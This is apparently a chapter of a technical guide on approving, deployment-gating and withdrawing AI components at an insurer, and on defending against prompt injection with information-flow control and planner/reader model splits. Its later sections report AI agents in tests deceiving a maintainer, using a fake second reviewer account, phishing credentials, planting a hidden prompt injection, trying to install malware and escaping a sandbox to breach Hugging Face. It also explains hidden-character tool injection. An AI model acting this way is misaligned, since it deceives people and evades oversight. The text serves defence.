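| Model weights | Platform engineer | Senior claims handler | Signature on the original, record of the quantisation, quarantine test results | 12 months | A new file hash, or a security notice about the original |
| Training data | Engineer who will train the model | Data protection officer | Signed list of items, licences, filter logs | One training run | Any change to the list, or a withdrawn licence |
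| Retrieval data | Claims data manager | Claims lawyer | Named sources, comparison with court texts and paid invoices | 6 months for each source | A new source, a new field or a changed import program |
| Prompt or instruction file | Claims manager | A second claims manager | Old and new text side by side, test results for both | 6 months | Any edit, or a new model version |
| Skill | Employee who wants it | A programmer and an expert in the task | Reviews of the text and scripts, full list of dependencies | 6 months | A change to any file or dependency |
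| Tool | Head of claims IT | Programmer from another team | Package hash, full tool definitions, network log from quarantine | 6 months, or 3 for a remote service | A new release, definition or permission |
| Assembled system | Head of claims | Chief risk officer | End-to-end test of the exact versions listed | 12 months | Any change above, except a routine data delivery |

The proposer is normally the component's owner. The time limits are a matter of judgement, and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards, leaves most such intervals for each organisation to set. A remote service has the shortest limit here because its operator can change it without sending the insurer anything. If a component's hash has not changed when its approval expires, the approvers can reuse most of the old evidence. They mainly need to check for new security notices and ask whether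 anyone still uses the component.

Because nobody can approve the price feed by hand every morning, the approvers examine its sources, the program that imports it and the limits that program applies. The program then admits each delivery that passes. SLSA's *Source*, the project's requirements for accepting changes to source code, allows a similar exception for a "trusted robot", meaning automation that acts only in defined contexts and that no single person can influence. The insurer must therefore prevent any engineer from changing the import program alone. Otherwise, that engineer could raise the 5% limit on daily price changes and let any change through.

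### What an approval record contains

Once the insurer has tested its own quantised copy of the model, the record might contain:

- the hash of the model file
- the purpose, here drafting replies to claims for the claims department
- the hashes of the inventory entry and the test results
- the names of the proposer and both approvers
- the date, the expiry date and any conditions

Both approvers sign the record, so nobody can alter it later without invalidating the signatures. The release program then compares the record with the file and with the system requesting it.

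An approval applies only to its stated purpose. Suppose the marketing department wants to use the same model to answer complaints on social media. Although the file's hash matches, marketing needs its own approval because the purpose is different. That approval can reuse the evidence about the model's origin but not the tests on closed claims.

SLSA has equivalent rules for source code. An approval applies only to the final revision, so reviewers must also examine any changes made during the review. It also applies to only one context, such as one branch of one repository, so moving reviewed code to another context normally requires another review.

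The customer can't hash a rented model or remote tool, so the record can instead list the supplier's dated version, the contract and the latest weekly test results.

### Testing the parts together

Components that are approved separately can still fail when they are used together. Suppose the assistant emails disputed claims to a claims handler. Its prompt passed every test, including all 60 disputed claims, and the email tool delivered all its test messages, but through a dummy mail server. The insurer's real server rejects any message to an address that isn't on the claim, and the handlers' addresses aren't. No disputed claim would reach a handler.

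Security faults can also appear only when components are combined. For instance, a new model may follow a planted instruction that the old one ignored. The last row of the approval table therefore requires a test of the whole system, with the production mail rules and with invented customers as recipients.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly. If the insurer keeps two approved versions of each of seven separately approved items, it could assemble 2^7 = 128 different systems. It needs to test only the combination it intends to run, but the approval must then cover only that combination.

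The insurer can record the combination by listing every component's hash in a fixed order and hashing the list. Substituting any component changes the final hash. The price feed's data changes every day, and including its hash would make the approval lapse each morning, so the list instead contains the hashes of the feed's import program and approved source list.

### Separation of duties

A person who can both propose a component and approve it can let anything into the system, whether by mistake or on purpose. Separation of duties prevents this by giving the two powers to different people. NIST says its purpose is to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion", meaning that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

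Under the NIST control, the organisation first decides which duties to separate and writes them down. It then sets people's access rights to match, because a written rule does little if the system lets people approve their own proposals. NIST adds that the staff who administer access rights shouldn't also administer the audit records, because an administrator with both powers could make herself an approver, admit a file and delete the evidence.

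NIST also warns that a violation can span several systems. At the insurer, an engineer might have no approval rights in the request system but own the account that writes to the internal registry. Checking each system by itself would miss this, so someone has to list what each person can do across all of them.

Another NIST control assigns the design of the change process to people who aren't directly involved in developing the system. Otherwise, a development team under pressure could design a more convenient process for itself.

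Dual authorisation is stricter because it requires two people to agree to the same action. NIST's control on changes, as reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, requires both people to be qualified to judge whether the change correctly implements what was approved, and holds both accountable for it. It suggests rotating the duty, because two people who always work together could collude more easily. The related text in G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53* tells organisations to weigh the risk of waiting for a second person when public safety requires an immediate response. The insurer can avoid most of that risk by requiring two people to admit a component but only one to withdraw it.

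### Two-party review of code

SLSA requires two-party review at Level 4, the highest level of its source track, which means that two trusted persons have to agree to every change to a protected branch (a line of development that the project's rules protect). A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. One other trusted person has to review a change that a trusted person wrote, and two have to review a change from an outsider. A project with a single maintainer therefore can't meet this requirement.

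Almost everything in the insurer's assistant comes from outside the company. An engineer who requests an outside tool may not have read its code, so the request shouldn't count as a review. The closest equivalent of SLSA's rule requires two employees to examine the tool, so the approval table assigns both a subject expert and the head of information security.

SLSA also requires the system to show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do. This is easy for text but not for model weights, so people who approve weights judge the signature, the rebuild record and the test results instead.

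The rules have to stay on continuously. If an administrator switches off the review requirement for an afternoon, SLSA treats the record of compliance as broken and restarts it from a later revision. The insurer should likewise treat anything admitted during such a gap as unapproved.

### What laboratories publish

Some frontier laboratories say they require more than one person to approve access to their model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for ASL-3, a tier of its safety policy, including two-party authorisation for access to weights. OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research infrastructure security describes multi-party approval for access to storage that holds weights.

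These rules are meant to stop theft, so they cover who may access the weights. Neither announcement says who must approve an outsider's dataset, prompt or tool before it enters a product, or gives a figure for how often the second person refuses. Both companies have since changed their safeguards, and their current practice may be stricter.

### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how the two reviewers' mistakes overlap. Suppose each one misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given fault with probability

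0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

so 4% of faults get through. But if both reviewers rely on the same scanner and look no further, they miss exactly the faults that the scanner misses. The pair then lets through 20%, no better than one person.

Most pairs fall somewhere between. If each reviewer misses a share p of faults and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.20 and r = 0.5, this comes to 12%. Out of 1,000 faulty components, two independent reviewers would both pass 40, two partly dependent reviewers 120, and two fully dependent reviewers 200. Adding a third reviewer who uses the same scanner wouldn't reduce the 200.

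Content filters are programs that inspect files passing between secure networks. NIST counts two of them as independent only if they use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. Two products from different sellers may fail this test if both contain the same library. The same reasoning applies to human reviewers, though the definition doesn't mention them. Two reviewers should use different scanners, or one should run the component while the other reads it. They should also write down their findings before they talk, since a confident reviewer can easily persuade a hesitant one that an odd line is harmless.

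The insurer can measure how often both reviewers miss the same faults by planting known ones. Suppose it gives both reviewers the same 20 faulty components, and each misses four. If their mistakes were independent, they would have 0.8 misses in common on average (20 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same four, the second review catches nothing the first missed. Twenty components are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to detect two reviewers who depend on the same scanner.

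### Seeing the text that the model reads

Two careful reviewers can still approve a malicious tool if their screen doesn't show the whole definition. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, July 2026) examines the gap between what an approver sees and what the model receives. Rashidi built a working MCP client and server and tried eight ways of putting an attacker's text into the information a server supplies about its tools. With all eight, the text reached the point where an application would pass it to a model.

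One of them hid the instruction from the approver by using characters originally meant for marking the language of a text. These characters are part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, and most screens show nothing for them, not even a blank box. The approver in Rashidi's example would see only "Formats code neatly.", while the model would also receive a hidden instruction to leak data.

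Rashidi also tried a rug pull, changing a tool's definition after the user had approved it. The protocol did not require the user to approve the tool again, because consent is tied to the tool's name rather than its contents.

The approval screen in these tests was a simulation that removed invisible characters. Rashidi didn't test a commercial product or whether a model would obey the hidden text, so the study can't establish how often such an attack would succeed. Still, the tests show that an approval screen can look complete while omitting an instruction, which is enough to justify checking for such omissions.

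Binding the approval to a hash doesn't solve the problem. If the reviewer approved a definition with hidden text, the hash would match every time and the system would faithfully deliver the attacker's instruction. The reviewer therefore has to see the exact text that the model will read. In practice:

1. The program that shows the definition to the reviewer takes it from the same stored copy that the gateway will send to the model.
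2. It displays every field in full, including notes on parameters and default values. In one of Rashidi's examples, the default setting for a test tool switched off the isolation that was meant to contain it.
3. It shows a visible mark for any character that normally has no visible form. The insurer's tools have no need for such characters, so it can simply reject definitions that contain them.
4. The reviewer approves the hash of that stored copy.

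The same steps work for system prompts. The published prompt can also differ from the live one, as it did when xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025.

### Tired approvers

Even an accurate approval screen does not help if the approver has stopped reading it. Approvers are more likely to stop reading as the number of requests grows, especially when nearly all of them are harmless.

The approval log may not show whether a reviewer reads what they approve. Suppose 10 of 1,000 components are faulty. A careful reviewer who misses 20% of faults and never rejects a good component would approve 992, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading would approve all 1,000. The careful reviewer would reject an average of only 0.4 components per 50 decisions, so 50 approvals in a row are not enough to tell the two reviewers apart.

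The insurer can tell the two reviewers apart by planting 10 known bad components in the queue over a year. The careful reviewer should catch about eight, and the other will catch none. The release program has to have the planted files' hashes on its blocked list, so that none can reach production even if a reviewer approves it.

Grouping tool updates into a monthly round also helps, because it gives people fewer decisions to make. Software can check things such as whether two hashes match, and an approver shouldn't have to review a request that has already failed an automatic check.

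Open-source projects face a harder version of this problem because strangers control how many requests arrive. Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. One of them writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that a surge of poor contributions from coding agents strained their ability to review submissions. The project now requires a human to take part in any new code and show that they understand it. This moves some of the work back to the person proposing the change, and a company can ask the same of employees who request a component.

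### Pressure to say yes

The matplotlib maintainer wrote his account after enforcing that rule. He had closed a change proposed by an AI agent, and the agent responded by publishing a personal attack on him. He believes it was trying to shame him into accepting the code.

A more elaborate attempt came in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network. AISI had given it open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block harmful hacking. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by infecting myNetwork, a real open-source program. It opened a GitHub account and proposed a change containing code to install malware.

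Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had come across the project, posted a warning. The agent then altered its code, claimed that the malicious part had been left in by accident after private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. It also posted from a second account, posing as a separate reviewer who had checked the update and found it useful.

Demir told Reuters, in a story NDTV ran as *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that he thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me". The two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, assessed it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change. The attempt had lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

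AISI disclosed the case on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that human review and caution prevented the worst outcomes, but that several cases were close and relied on people's vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs and no evidence of real-world harm. The conditions were unusual, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

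The agent's methods would work just as well for a human attacker, and each one suggests a rule for approvers:

- Endorsements from outside carry no weight as approvals. SLSA lets untrusted people review a change but not approve it, so the second account's support would have counted for nothing.
- The approver keeps the hash of the version that raised the alarm. The agent edited its code to look harmless once someone had challenged it, and without a saved copy the argument comes down to memory.
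- Approvers need well-protected accounts. The agent also sent deceptive emails in an attempt to steal login details so that it could accept the change itself.

Inside a company, pressure to approve a component usually comes from colleagues. The insurer's head of claims may have promised to deliver the assistant by a certain date, and the programmer reviewing the email tool may hope for a promotion. So an approver should not report to the person who wants the component. A proposer who disagrees with a refusal can ask for another qualified reviewer, who sees the original objection.

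A lack of response must not count as approval either. One of NIST's optional controls has software flag change requests that have waited too long for a decision, but the software still blocks each change until the approval arrives.

### AI systems as reviewers

Under SLSA's rules, an AI reviewer's approval wouldn't count towards two-party review, because a trusted person has to be human. The AI reviewer probably wouldn't qualify for an exemption as a trusted robot either. A trusted robot must be something that no one party can influence alone, and a language model that reads a stranger's file may follow instructions that the stranger put there.

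The agent in the AISI test tried this. SC Media reports that it posted a hidden prompt injection on another project by the same developer to manipulate the developer's own AI coding assistant. A model reading the page could have followed the hidden text as an instruction, even though a human reviewer might never have seen it.

Two AI reviewers built on the same model are likely to miss many of the same faults. Similarly, a model that reviews code it wrote is likely to miss many of its own mistakes.

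An AI reviewer is still useful if it can raise objections but not approve anything. It can read every line of a long skill and compare each script with the skill's stated purpose. Someone who fools it only avoids a warning, and two people still have to examine the component. The AI reviewer should run in quarantine without credentials, and the human reviewers should record their own findings before they read its report.

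## Refusing to deploy a component whose origin is unresolved

Even after two people sign an approval for the insurer's model, an engineer can start the assistant with a different file. To prevent this, the insurer needs a deployment gate, a program that checks each component against a written policy before the assistant starts. The gate should fail closed, meaning it blocks the start if any check fails or can't finish.

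The policy is a machine-readable file that lists, for each component, the approved hash, the required signer, the required attestations, the component's purpose and the date its approval expires. Anyone who can edit this file can admit any component, so an edit needs two approvers, as a new component does.

### A gate for models and data

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that relies on two kinds of signed claims. Training claims describe how the maker produced a component, including the data, code, software environment and settings. Release claims cover what a user needs to know to run it safely, such as its file format, whether it contains its own code, and what network and file access it needs. Each claim includes the component's hash, so nobody can reuse the claim for a different file with the same name.

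The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the component and records why. In the researchers' example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the files and quarantines them. Its record lists what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by converting the model to a safer format or obtaining a signature. Staff can also load the model in isolation, and the gate blocks the model if it tries to reach the internet.

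This is a four-page position paper, and the researchers have not yet run their tests. They plan to measure coverage, the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule, and how many harmless components the gate holds up. Deployers should pay more attention to the second measure, because a gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on coverage.

### One check at the insurer

Suppose an engineer sets up a second server for the claims assistant, and the insurer has signed its own quantised copy of the model. The gate works through these steps:

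1. It looks up every component in the policy and stops if one isn't there.
2. It hashes the files on the new server.
3. It verifies the signatures. For the quantised copy, it expects the insurer's signature, because the laboratory signed only the original.
4. It reads the signed record of the quantisation and confirms that the work started from the laboratory's verified original.
5. It checks that two authorised people approved this hash for drafting claims replies, that neither of them proposed it, and that the approval hasn't expired.
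6. It hashes the full list of components and compares the result with the approved combination.
7. It saves the results and starts the assistant only if every check succeeded.

The second step catches the engineer's mistake of copying the model from a colleague's laptop, which still held the stranger's copy under the same file name. That copy would probably have answered test questions well, but its hash doesn't match, so the assistant doesn't start.

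The gate needs a fast check and a slow check. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends that checks on deployment requests finish quickly, typically in milliseconds, but hashing the insurer's 35 GB model takes about 18 seconds. The fast check can therefore compare the hashes listed in the request with the policy. The slow check runs on the server and hashes the actual files just before the model loads.

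### Existing tools for checking models

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a free program called the model validation operator. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods. If a new pod has a certain label, the operator adds a small program that runs first and checks that the model was signed by an identity the deployer has specified. If the check fails, the pod doesn't start.

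The operator ignores pods without the label, so an engineer who forgets it gets an unchecked model. An outage could have the same effect. The operator works by modifying deployment requests, and Kubernetes advises letting such programs fail open, so that requests go through unmodified when the program is down. Kubernetes also advises checking the final result separately. The insurer should let the operator fail open and add a separate check that rejects any pod that uses the model store without the verification program, whether because of a missing label or an outage.

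Sigstore describes the operator as an early version under rapid development. Red Hat sells supported versions of these tools, and on 8 June its *RHSA-2026:24483* (2026) announced the general release of a command-line program for signing and verifying models. But Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Technology previews* lists the operator among features that the company doesn't recommend for production.

For a single assistant, a start-up script that runs the command-line program is probably enough. The script should continue only after an explicit success and should treat a crash, a time-out or an empty answer as a failure.

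### Failed checks, missing records and outages

A check can fail to succeed for very different reasons, and the people who respond need to know which one applies.

| Situation | What it suggests | New deployment | Systems already running | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed check: a hash or signature doesn't match | Tampering or a mix-up | Block it and keep the file as evidence | Check every copy now and isolate any that fails | Security team, at any hour |
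| Missing record: no signature, attestation or current approval | Usually poor record-keeping | Hold it in quarantine | Continue until a set date if the hash still matches | The component's owner |
| Checking service unavailable | Nothing about the component | Wait and try again | Continue | Platform engineer |

A failed check, a missing record and an unavailable checking service all stop a new deployment, because an attacker can turn one into another. Someone who has altered a signed model can delete the signature file, so the gate finds no record instead of a failed check. An attacker might also overload the checking service, hoping the deployment system will skip the check.

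The responses should still differ. If the security team received an urgent alarm for every expired approval, it would soon pay less attention to alarms about mismatched hashes.

### Failing closed without a deadlock

When a checking program doesn't respond, Kubernetes rejects the request by default. Gatekeeper, an open-source policy checker for Kubernetes, instead lets requests through by default while it is down, and a later audit looks for anything that broke the rules, according to its *Failing Closed*. That can be too late for a malicious component, since code like the LiteLLM malware steals credentials as soon as it runs. Operators can have these requests rejected by changing one Gatekeeper setting from "Ignore" to "Fail".

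Failing closed can create a deadlock. If a cluster loses all its machines, Gatekeeper stops running. A new machine then can't be added until Gatekeeper approves it, but Gatekeeper can't run until there is a machine for it. An administrator can break the deadlock by deleting Gatekeeper's configuration, which Kubernetes allows without Gatekeeper's approval. An insider could disable Gatekeeper in the same way, so few people should have permission to delete the configuration, and every deletion should trigger an alarm.

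*Fail Open Mitigation*, by Styra, which sells policy-checking software, recommends that checks covering all resources fail open, with monitoring to find whatever got through. This is reasonable for a check that could freeze an entire cluster, but the insurer's gate needs to cover only the claims assistant. If the gate goes down, the running assistant continues, and the only effect is that staff can't start a new copy.

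The insurer can also run the gate on two machines that don't share a power supply or network switch. Gatekeeper's documentation warns that it is hard to identify everything a cluster depends on, so the engineers should switch the gate off in a test cluster and see what stops working.

### Options while the origin stays unresolved

Once the gate has held a component for lack of evidence, someone has to decide what to do with it.

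| Option | When it makes sense | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Seek evidence | An identifiable person or company has the answer | The data vendor named most of its sources |
| Replace it | A component with a known maker can do the job | The claims manager rewrote the pasted part of the prompt |
| Rebuild it from known parts | The original is available and the process is manageable | Engineers quantised the laboratory's original model |
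| Confine it | It is useful without access to customers, secrets or working systems | An analyst examines the second set of repair prices offline |
| Refuse it | The other options are impossible or cost too much | The second set never enters the assistant |

The second set of repair prices is the only part of the insurer's data feed whose origin is still unresolved. The insurer gives the vendor 30 days to name the supplier. Meanwhile, an analyst compares the prices with the garage panel's on an isolated machine and finds that they add only a few rare parts. The vendor still won't name the supplier, so the insurer deletes the second set. The assistant passes claims involving those rare parts to a claims handler.

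Confinement has to be built into the system, because a "research only" label won't stop a colleague from connecting the assistant to the wrong folder. A confined component needs the same isolation as one in quarantine, and its output has to stay on the isolated machine until someone has checked it. This matters especially for a model, because its traits could pass to another model trained on its output.

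### Calculating when to refuse

Refusing a component usually costs time, and accepting it risks a loss. If *p* is the chance that the component causes harm, *L* is the loss if it does, and *C* is the cost of refusing it, then refusal has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a delay would cost the insurer $20,000, and a malicious model could cause a loss of $2 million. The insurer should refuse the model if the chance of that loss is higher than 1% (20,000 / 2,000,000).

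The cost of refusing is the cost of the cheapest acceptable alternative. If the engineers can quantise the original themselves for $5,000 without delaying the project, the threshold for the stranger's copy falls to 0.25%. The insurer should add the alternative's own risk to that threshold. If the engineers' copy has a 0.2% chance of causing the same loss, it is the better choice when the stranger's copy has more than a 0.45% chance of causing that loss.

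Confining a component reduces the possible loss, so a higher chance of harm is acceptable. If an isolated test machine limits the loss to $50,000 and refusing the component would still cost $20,000, the insurer can accept up to a 40% chance of harm.

The insurer seldom knows the chance of harm. The surveys of public skills found that 0.16% to 1.9% were malicious, excluding the ClawHavoc campaign. If every malicious component caused the full $2 million loss, the expected loss would be $3,200 at the lowest share and $38,000 at the highest. The insurer would accept the component at the lower figure and refuse it at the higher one. The surveys did not cover quantised models, and a malicious component might never harm this insurer.

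The insurer's own experience won't settle the matter either. If each component had a 1% chance of causing harm, 300 in a row would still be harmless about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so an organisation would need about 300 comparable components without an incident before it could reasonably claim that the risk was below 1%. A component with an undiscovered backdoor would also be counted as harmless.

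The rule for accepting components of unknown origin can also change the chance that one is malicious. If many companies started accepting anonymous copies of a popular model, attackers would have more reason to publish malicious ones.

The threshold is still useful because it shows how much evidence the person proposing the component must provide. Nobody can show that the stranger's model has less than a 1% chance of causing harm in an assistant that reads customers' email, so the insurer should refuse it there. It is much easier to show that the chance is below 40% on an isolated machine. A company that couldn't survive a $2 million loss should set a stricter threshold than the formula gives, because the formula is based only on averages.

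### The case against strict refusal

Refusing every component with an unresolved field would exclude most public models and datasets. Few Hugging Face models name a training dataset, and none of the quantised copies that Liu and Tsai examined had a complete build record. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed provenance will always be available or reliable, so their gate can quarantine a component instead of blocking it.

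The rule could even exclude the laboratory's own model. Suppose the laboratory released it before August 2025 and hasn't published a summary of its training content, which EU law doesn't require for older models until 2 August 2027. The insurer knows who made the model and has verified the signature, but one field about its origin is unresolved. Refusing the model would stop the project, and the alternatives might have the same gap.

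Refusal may also lead people to use the component secretly. A team with a deadline could run the model on a personal account or an unregistered server, outside the inventory and without the insurer's limits. Suppose confined use could lose the insurer at most $50,000 and secret use could lose it $2 million, with the same chance of harm. If more than one in 40 refused teams used the model secretly, refusal would have a higher expected loss than confinement (50,000 / 2,000,000 = 1/40).

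These objections justify an exception process but don't justify letting unknown components in by default.

### Exceptions that expire

An exception should cover a missing record but never a failed check. A missing training summary leaves a question open, whereas a mismatched hash shows that the file isn't the one the approvers examined. The exception record should contain:

- the component's hash and the unresolved field
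- the reason nobody can resolve it now, and the name of the person who will keep trying
- the permitted purpose and any extra limits
- an expiry date
- the signatures of two approvers who didn't request the component

For the laboratory's model, the insurer signs an exception that ends on 2 August 2027. Until then, staff repeat the tests with planted instructions every month. If the laboratory hasn't published its summary by that date, the gate stops accepting the model unless the approvers make a new decision. The gate must also check running systems daily, because a check only at start-up would miss an exception that expires while a system is running.

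Emergencies need a faster route, such as the override for deployment checks described in Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*. An engineer adds a specific label to the request, and Google logs the override even if the program would have passed the checks. For Cloud Run, another of its services, Google Cloud asks for a written justification. Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* says the company's security monitoring can also report an override as a possible attempt to evade defences.

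The labelled override doesn't require a second person's signature, so it relies on someone reading the log afterwards. The insurer can require a second signature beforehand, since a claims assistant is rarely too urgent to wait for one. The insurer should also count its exceptions. If 30 of 50 components have one, either the policy requires records that hardly anyone can supply or the approvers are too lenient.

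### Withdrawing an approval

Sometimes a component turns out to be bad after the insurer has approved it. Any one authorised person can then withdraw the approval, and the work proceeds in this order:

1. **Block new copies.** Staff add the hash to the blocked list, so the gate refuses to start the component anywhere.
2. **Find the existing copies.** They search the inventory, running servers, backups and staff computers. They also look for components made from the bad one.
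3. **Isolate the affected systems.** They cut network access but keep the logs and a copy of the files for investigators.
4. **Return to an approved combination.** They restore the earlier model, prompt and tools together.
5. **Replace the keys.** They cancel every credential that the component could have reached and issue new ones to clean machines only.
6. **Trace the effects.** They identify the replies, payments or data that the component may have altered, and tell the people affected.

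Searching by hash alone can miss the copy that is actually in use. If the laboratory announced that its original model was compromised, a search for that model's hash would find nothing on the insurer's servers, because the insurer runs a quantised copy with a different hash. The inventory links the two by recording what each component was made from.

Blocking the hash doesn't stop a copy that is already running. Sigstore's operator, for example, verifies a model only when Kubernetes creates the pod, so staff have to find and stop existing pods themselves.

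A rollback also needs something safe to return to. When Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse its attack logs because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends having such a model vetted and ready before an incident. The insurer could approve a spare model in advance, or at least make sure staff can still handle claims by hand.

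The insurer should replace any key that may have been exposed, not only those it knows were stolen. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the attacker in the same intrusion obtained a key for signing identity tokens and used it to make new valid tokens. Cancelling only the stolen tokens would have left that key in use. The attacker had also encoded its traffic, and a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets involved.

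If someone steals the insurer's long-lived key for signing models, the insurer has to revoke it, check each file against a trustworthy record and sign the good files again. The method in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* reduces this problem with a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model.

### Removing bad data from a trained model

Deleting a poisoned document from a training set doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. That influence is spread across the weights, and no part of the model file corresponds to the document.

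The most dependable remedy is to retrain without the bad data, starting from a version of the model saved before that data was used. If the insurer had fine-tuned its model on several thousand claims letters, this would be affordable, provided it had kept the original model, the list of letters and the training settings. For a large model trained from scratch, it could mean repeating most of an enormous training run, which only the laboratory that built the model could do.

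Retraining also depends on records of where the data came from, because any poisoned documents that investigators miss could poison the new model too.

Machine unlearning adjusts the existing weights to reduce the influence of chosen examples, and it takes less computation than retraining from scratch. Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. After either repair, a model that no longer responds to the known trigger may still respond to an untested variation. The insurer should treat the repaired model as a new component with its own tests and approval. If it can't retrain the model from scratch, replacing it is safer than relying on the repair.

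### Hosted files after the Hugging Face intrusion

An intrusion at a site that hosts models raises doubts about every file people have downloaded from it. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's solutions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's account, in which the agent exploited the system that processes uploaded datasets, first to read secrets from the machine and then to run its own code.

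On 16 July Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site). It said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

A longer report followed on 27 July, running to 23 pages according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). In the summary Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says the agent accessed five customer datasets that appeared connected to the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

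The agent gained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code. noze reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to that code and that its published images and packages matched their expected hashes. Dubach rightly warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of a malicious release does not mean the agent lacked write access.

The evidence is strongest for the images and packages, because comparing hashes would reveal an altered file if the expected hashes were intact. The company also found no evidence of tampering with hosted models, but this finding is weaker because it depends on how complete the logs were and how well investigators searched them. noze noted that no outside forensic team had confirmed the company's findings when the report came out.

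The insurer doesn't have to rely on those findings for its own model, because the laboratory's signature doesn't depend on Hugging Face. The engineers verify the stored original against the signature again and replace their Hugging Face access token. For an unsigned file, they would need a hash that they or the maker had recorded before the agent entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Without one, they would return the file to quarantine.

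## Refusing to act on content of unknown origin at run time

The deployment gate checks everything the insurer's assistant starts with, but most of what the assistant reads arrives later. Claimants send emails and attachments, and tools return new results with every call. Nobody has approved this text, and having staff read all of it first would defeat the purpose of the assistant. Other systems also take in web pages, passages from retrieval stores that many people can write to, and notes saved from earlier conversations. An organisation therefore has to decide what its system may do with text whose origin nobody has checked.

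### A request inside a repair estimate

Suppose a claimant emails the insurer a repair estimate that contains a prompt injection. The text below the prices is a request for the assistant to send the claimant the ten most recent claims in the mailbox. A human claims handler would ignore or report the request, but the model may take it for an instruction.

The insurer's existing safeguards don't fully cover this case. Its mail server only sends to addresses on the claim, which include the claimant's own. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that if a network permits email at all, a planted instruction can send data out in a plausible message. The model ignored all 40 planted instructions in its approval tests, but 40 cases are weak evidence, and a stranger can reword a request as often as they like.

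Developers train models to ignore requests in content of unknown origin, and use filters to detect them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks got past a combination of two training methods every time, and past 12 other defences about as easily. Training and filters are still worth having, but it is more dependable to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to use ordinary code to control what it may do.

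### Labelling data by its source

This approach is called information-flow control, and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI agents in three steps.

1. **Label the data on arrival.** When a tool fetches something, the program that runs the agent attaches two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. The program relies on facts such as a sender's address that the mail server has authenticated, and ignores what the text claims about itself.
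2. **Carry the labels forward.** Anything made from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. If one piece is untrusted, so is the result.
3. **Check the labels before acting.** A consequential action, such as a payment, can proceed only if trusted data alone shaped the decision and the details that matter. A message can go only to people who may read everything in it.

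For example, a claimant's medical letter might be open to the claimant and the claims staff, and a repair invoice to the claimant, the claims staff and the garage. The permitted readers of a reply that draws on both are

{claimant, staff} ∩ {claimant, staff, garage} = {claimant, staff}

so the program won't send that reply to the garage.

Both checks would stop the request in the repair estimate. The request to send the files came from an untrusted document, and the claimant isn't allowed to read other customers' claims. The wording of the request makes no difference, because the code doesn't evaluate it.

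Provenance labels have to track what influenced a model's output as well as any text copied into it. For example, an email address can look ordinary even though a planted sentence led the model to choose it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of these methods, also concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from what influenced an action and not only from its content.

### One model plans and another reads

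Labels alone would make the assistant almost useless. Every claim starts with an untrusted email. Opening that email would make the model's whole context untrusted, so the assistant could never send a reply.

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. One plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. At the insurer, a reply to the claimant would work like this:

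1. The planning model receives the approved system prompt and the handler's request, both of which are trusted.
2. The email tool fetches the claimant's email and estimate. The controlling program stores them under names such as "estimate_1", labels them untrusted, and shows the planning model only the names.
3. The planning model asks for the damaged item, the price and the date. The reading model finds them in the estimate, and the program stores its answers under new names, still labelled untrusted.
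4. The planning model asks for a draft reply, which the reading model writes. The program stores the draft in the same way.
5. The planning model calls the email tool with the address from the insurer's claim record and the name of the draft.
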